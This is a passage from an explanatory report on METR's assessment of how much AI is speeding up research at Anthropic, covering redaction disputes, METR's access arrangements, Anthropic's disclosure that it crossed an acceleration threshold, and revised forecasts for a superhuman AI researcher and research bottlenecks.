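METR lists what it could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods had improved, and details of possible bottlenecks. Its staff write that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

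Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

His argument is persuasive for details of methods but less so for totals, such as how much more efficient training has become, because a rival could not learn from a total how to achieve the gain. A total would still reveal that the gain was possible, and scientists at Los Alamos warned in 1945 that other countries now knew this about the bomb. But other developers could already learn from METR's main conclusion that a large speed-up was possible and that AI had probably caused most of it.

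Brinsa is more concerned about delay. If each model helps to build the next, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure are when outsiders could act. As more progress happens in those months, outsiders fall further behind even if companies disclose as promptly as before.

METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing the redactions. When the assessment came out, METR already had better terms for other work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company said it had given six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems. These employees can publish assessments of risks and safety practices without prior approval, but Anthropic can still redact certain subjects, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. McCandlish says this arrangement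 is separate from the assessment of acceleration.

He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and where it stood against its policy. In the first week of November, the company said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for acceleration. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

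### Revised forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues say AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They say METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the change.

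They calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This can be consistent with the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, when AI was making research 1.9 times as fast, because that figure covers only improvement in methods. If methods supply half of all progress, a 1.9-fold gain in them raises the overall pace to only 1.45 times, well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply.

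The new forecast rests on several calculations. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but they are not independent because they all depend on information from one company.

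Lifland and colleagues also returned to their earlier model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, which had a median date of February 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, such futures had less than a 4 percent chance. The new date therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the model, and Lifland and colleagues cannot yet explain why the model failed. When they also required a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later. A true acceleration of 1.3 would undo much of the revision.

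In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he is now much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because it is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without additional computing power, which depends on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back a growing supply of AI labor.

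If AI labor really did double Anthropic's pace, the strictest bottleneck theories are wrong, including one that caps research output at about 1.4 times its present level however much labor is added. A bottleneck could still take effect later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the argument. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its staff changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they are not confident in their final view.
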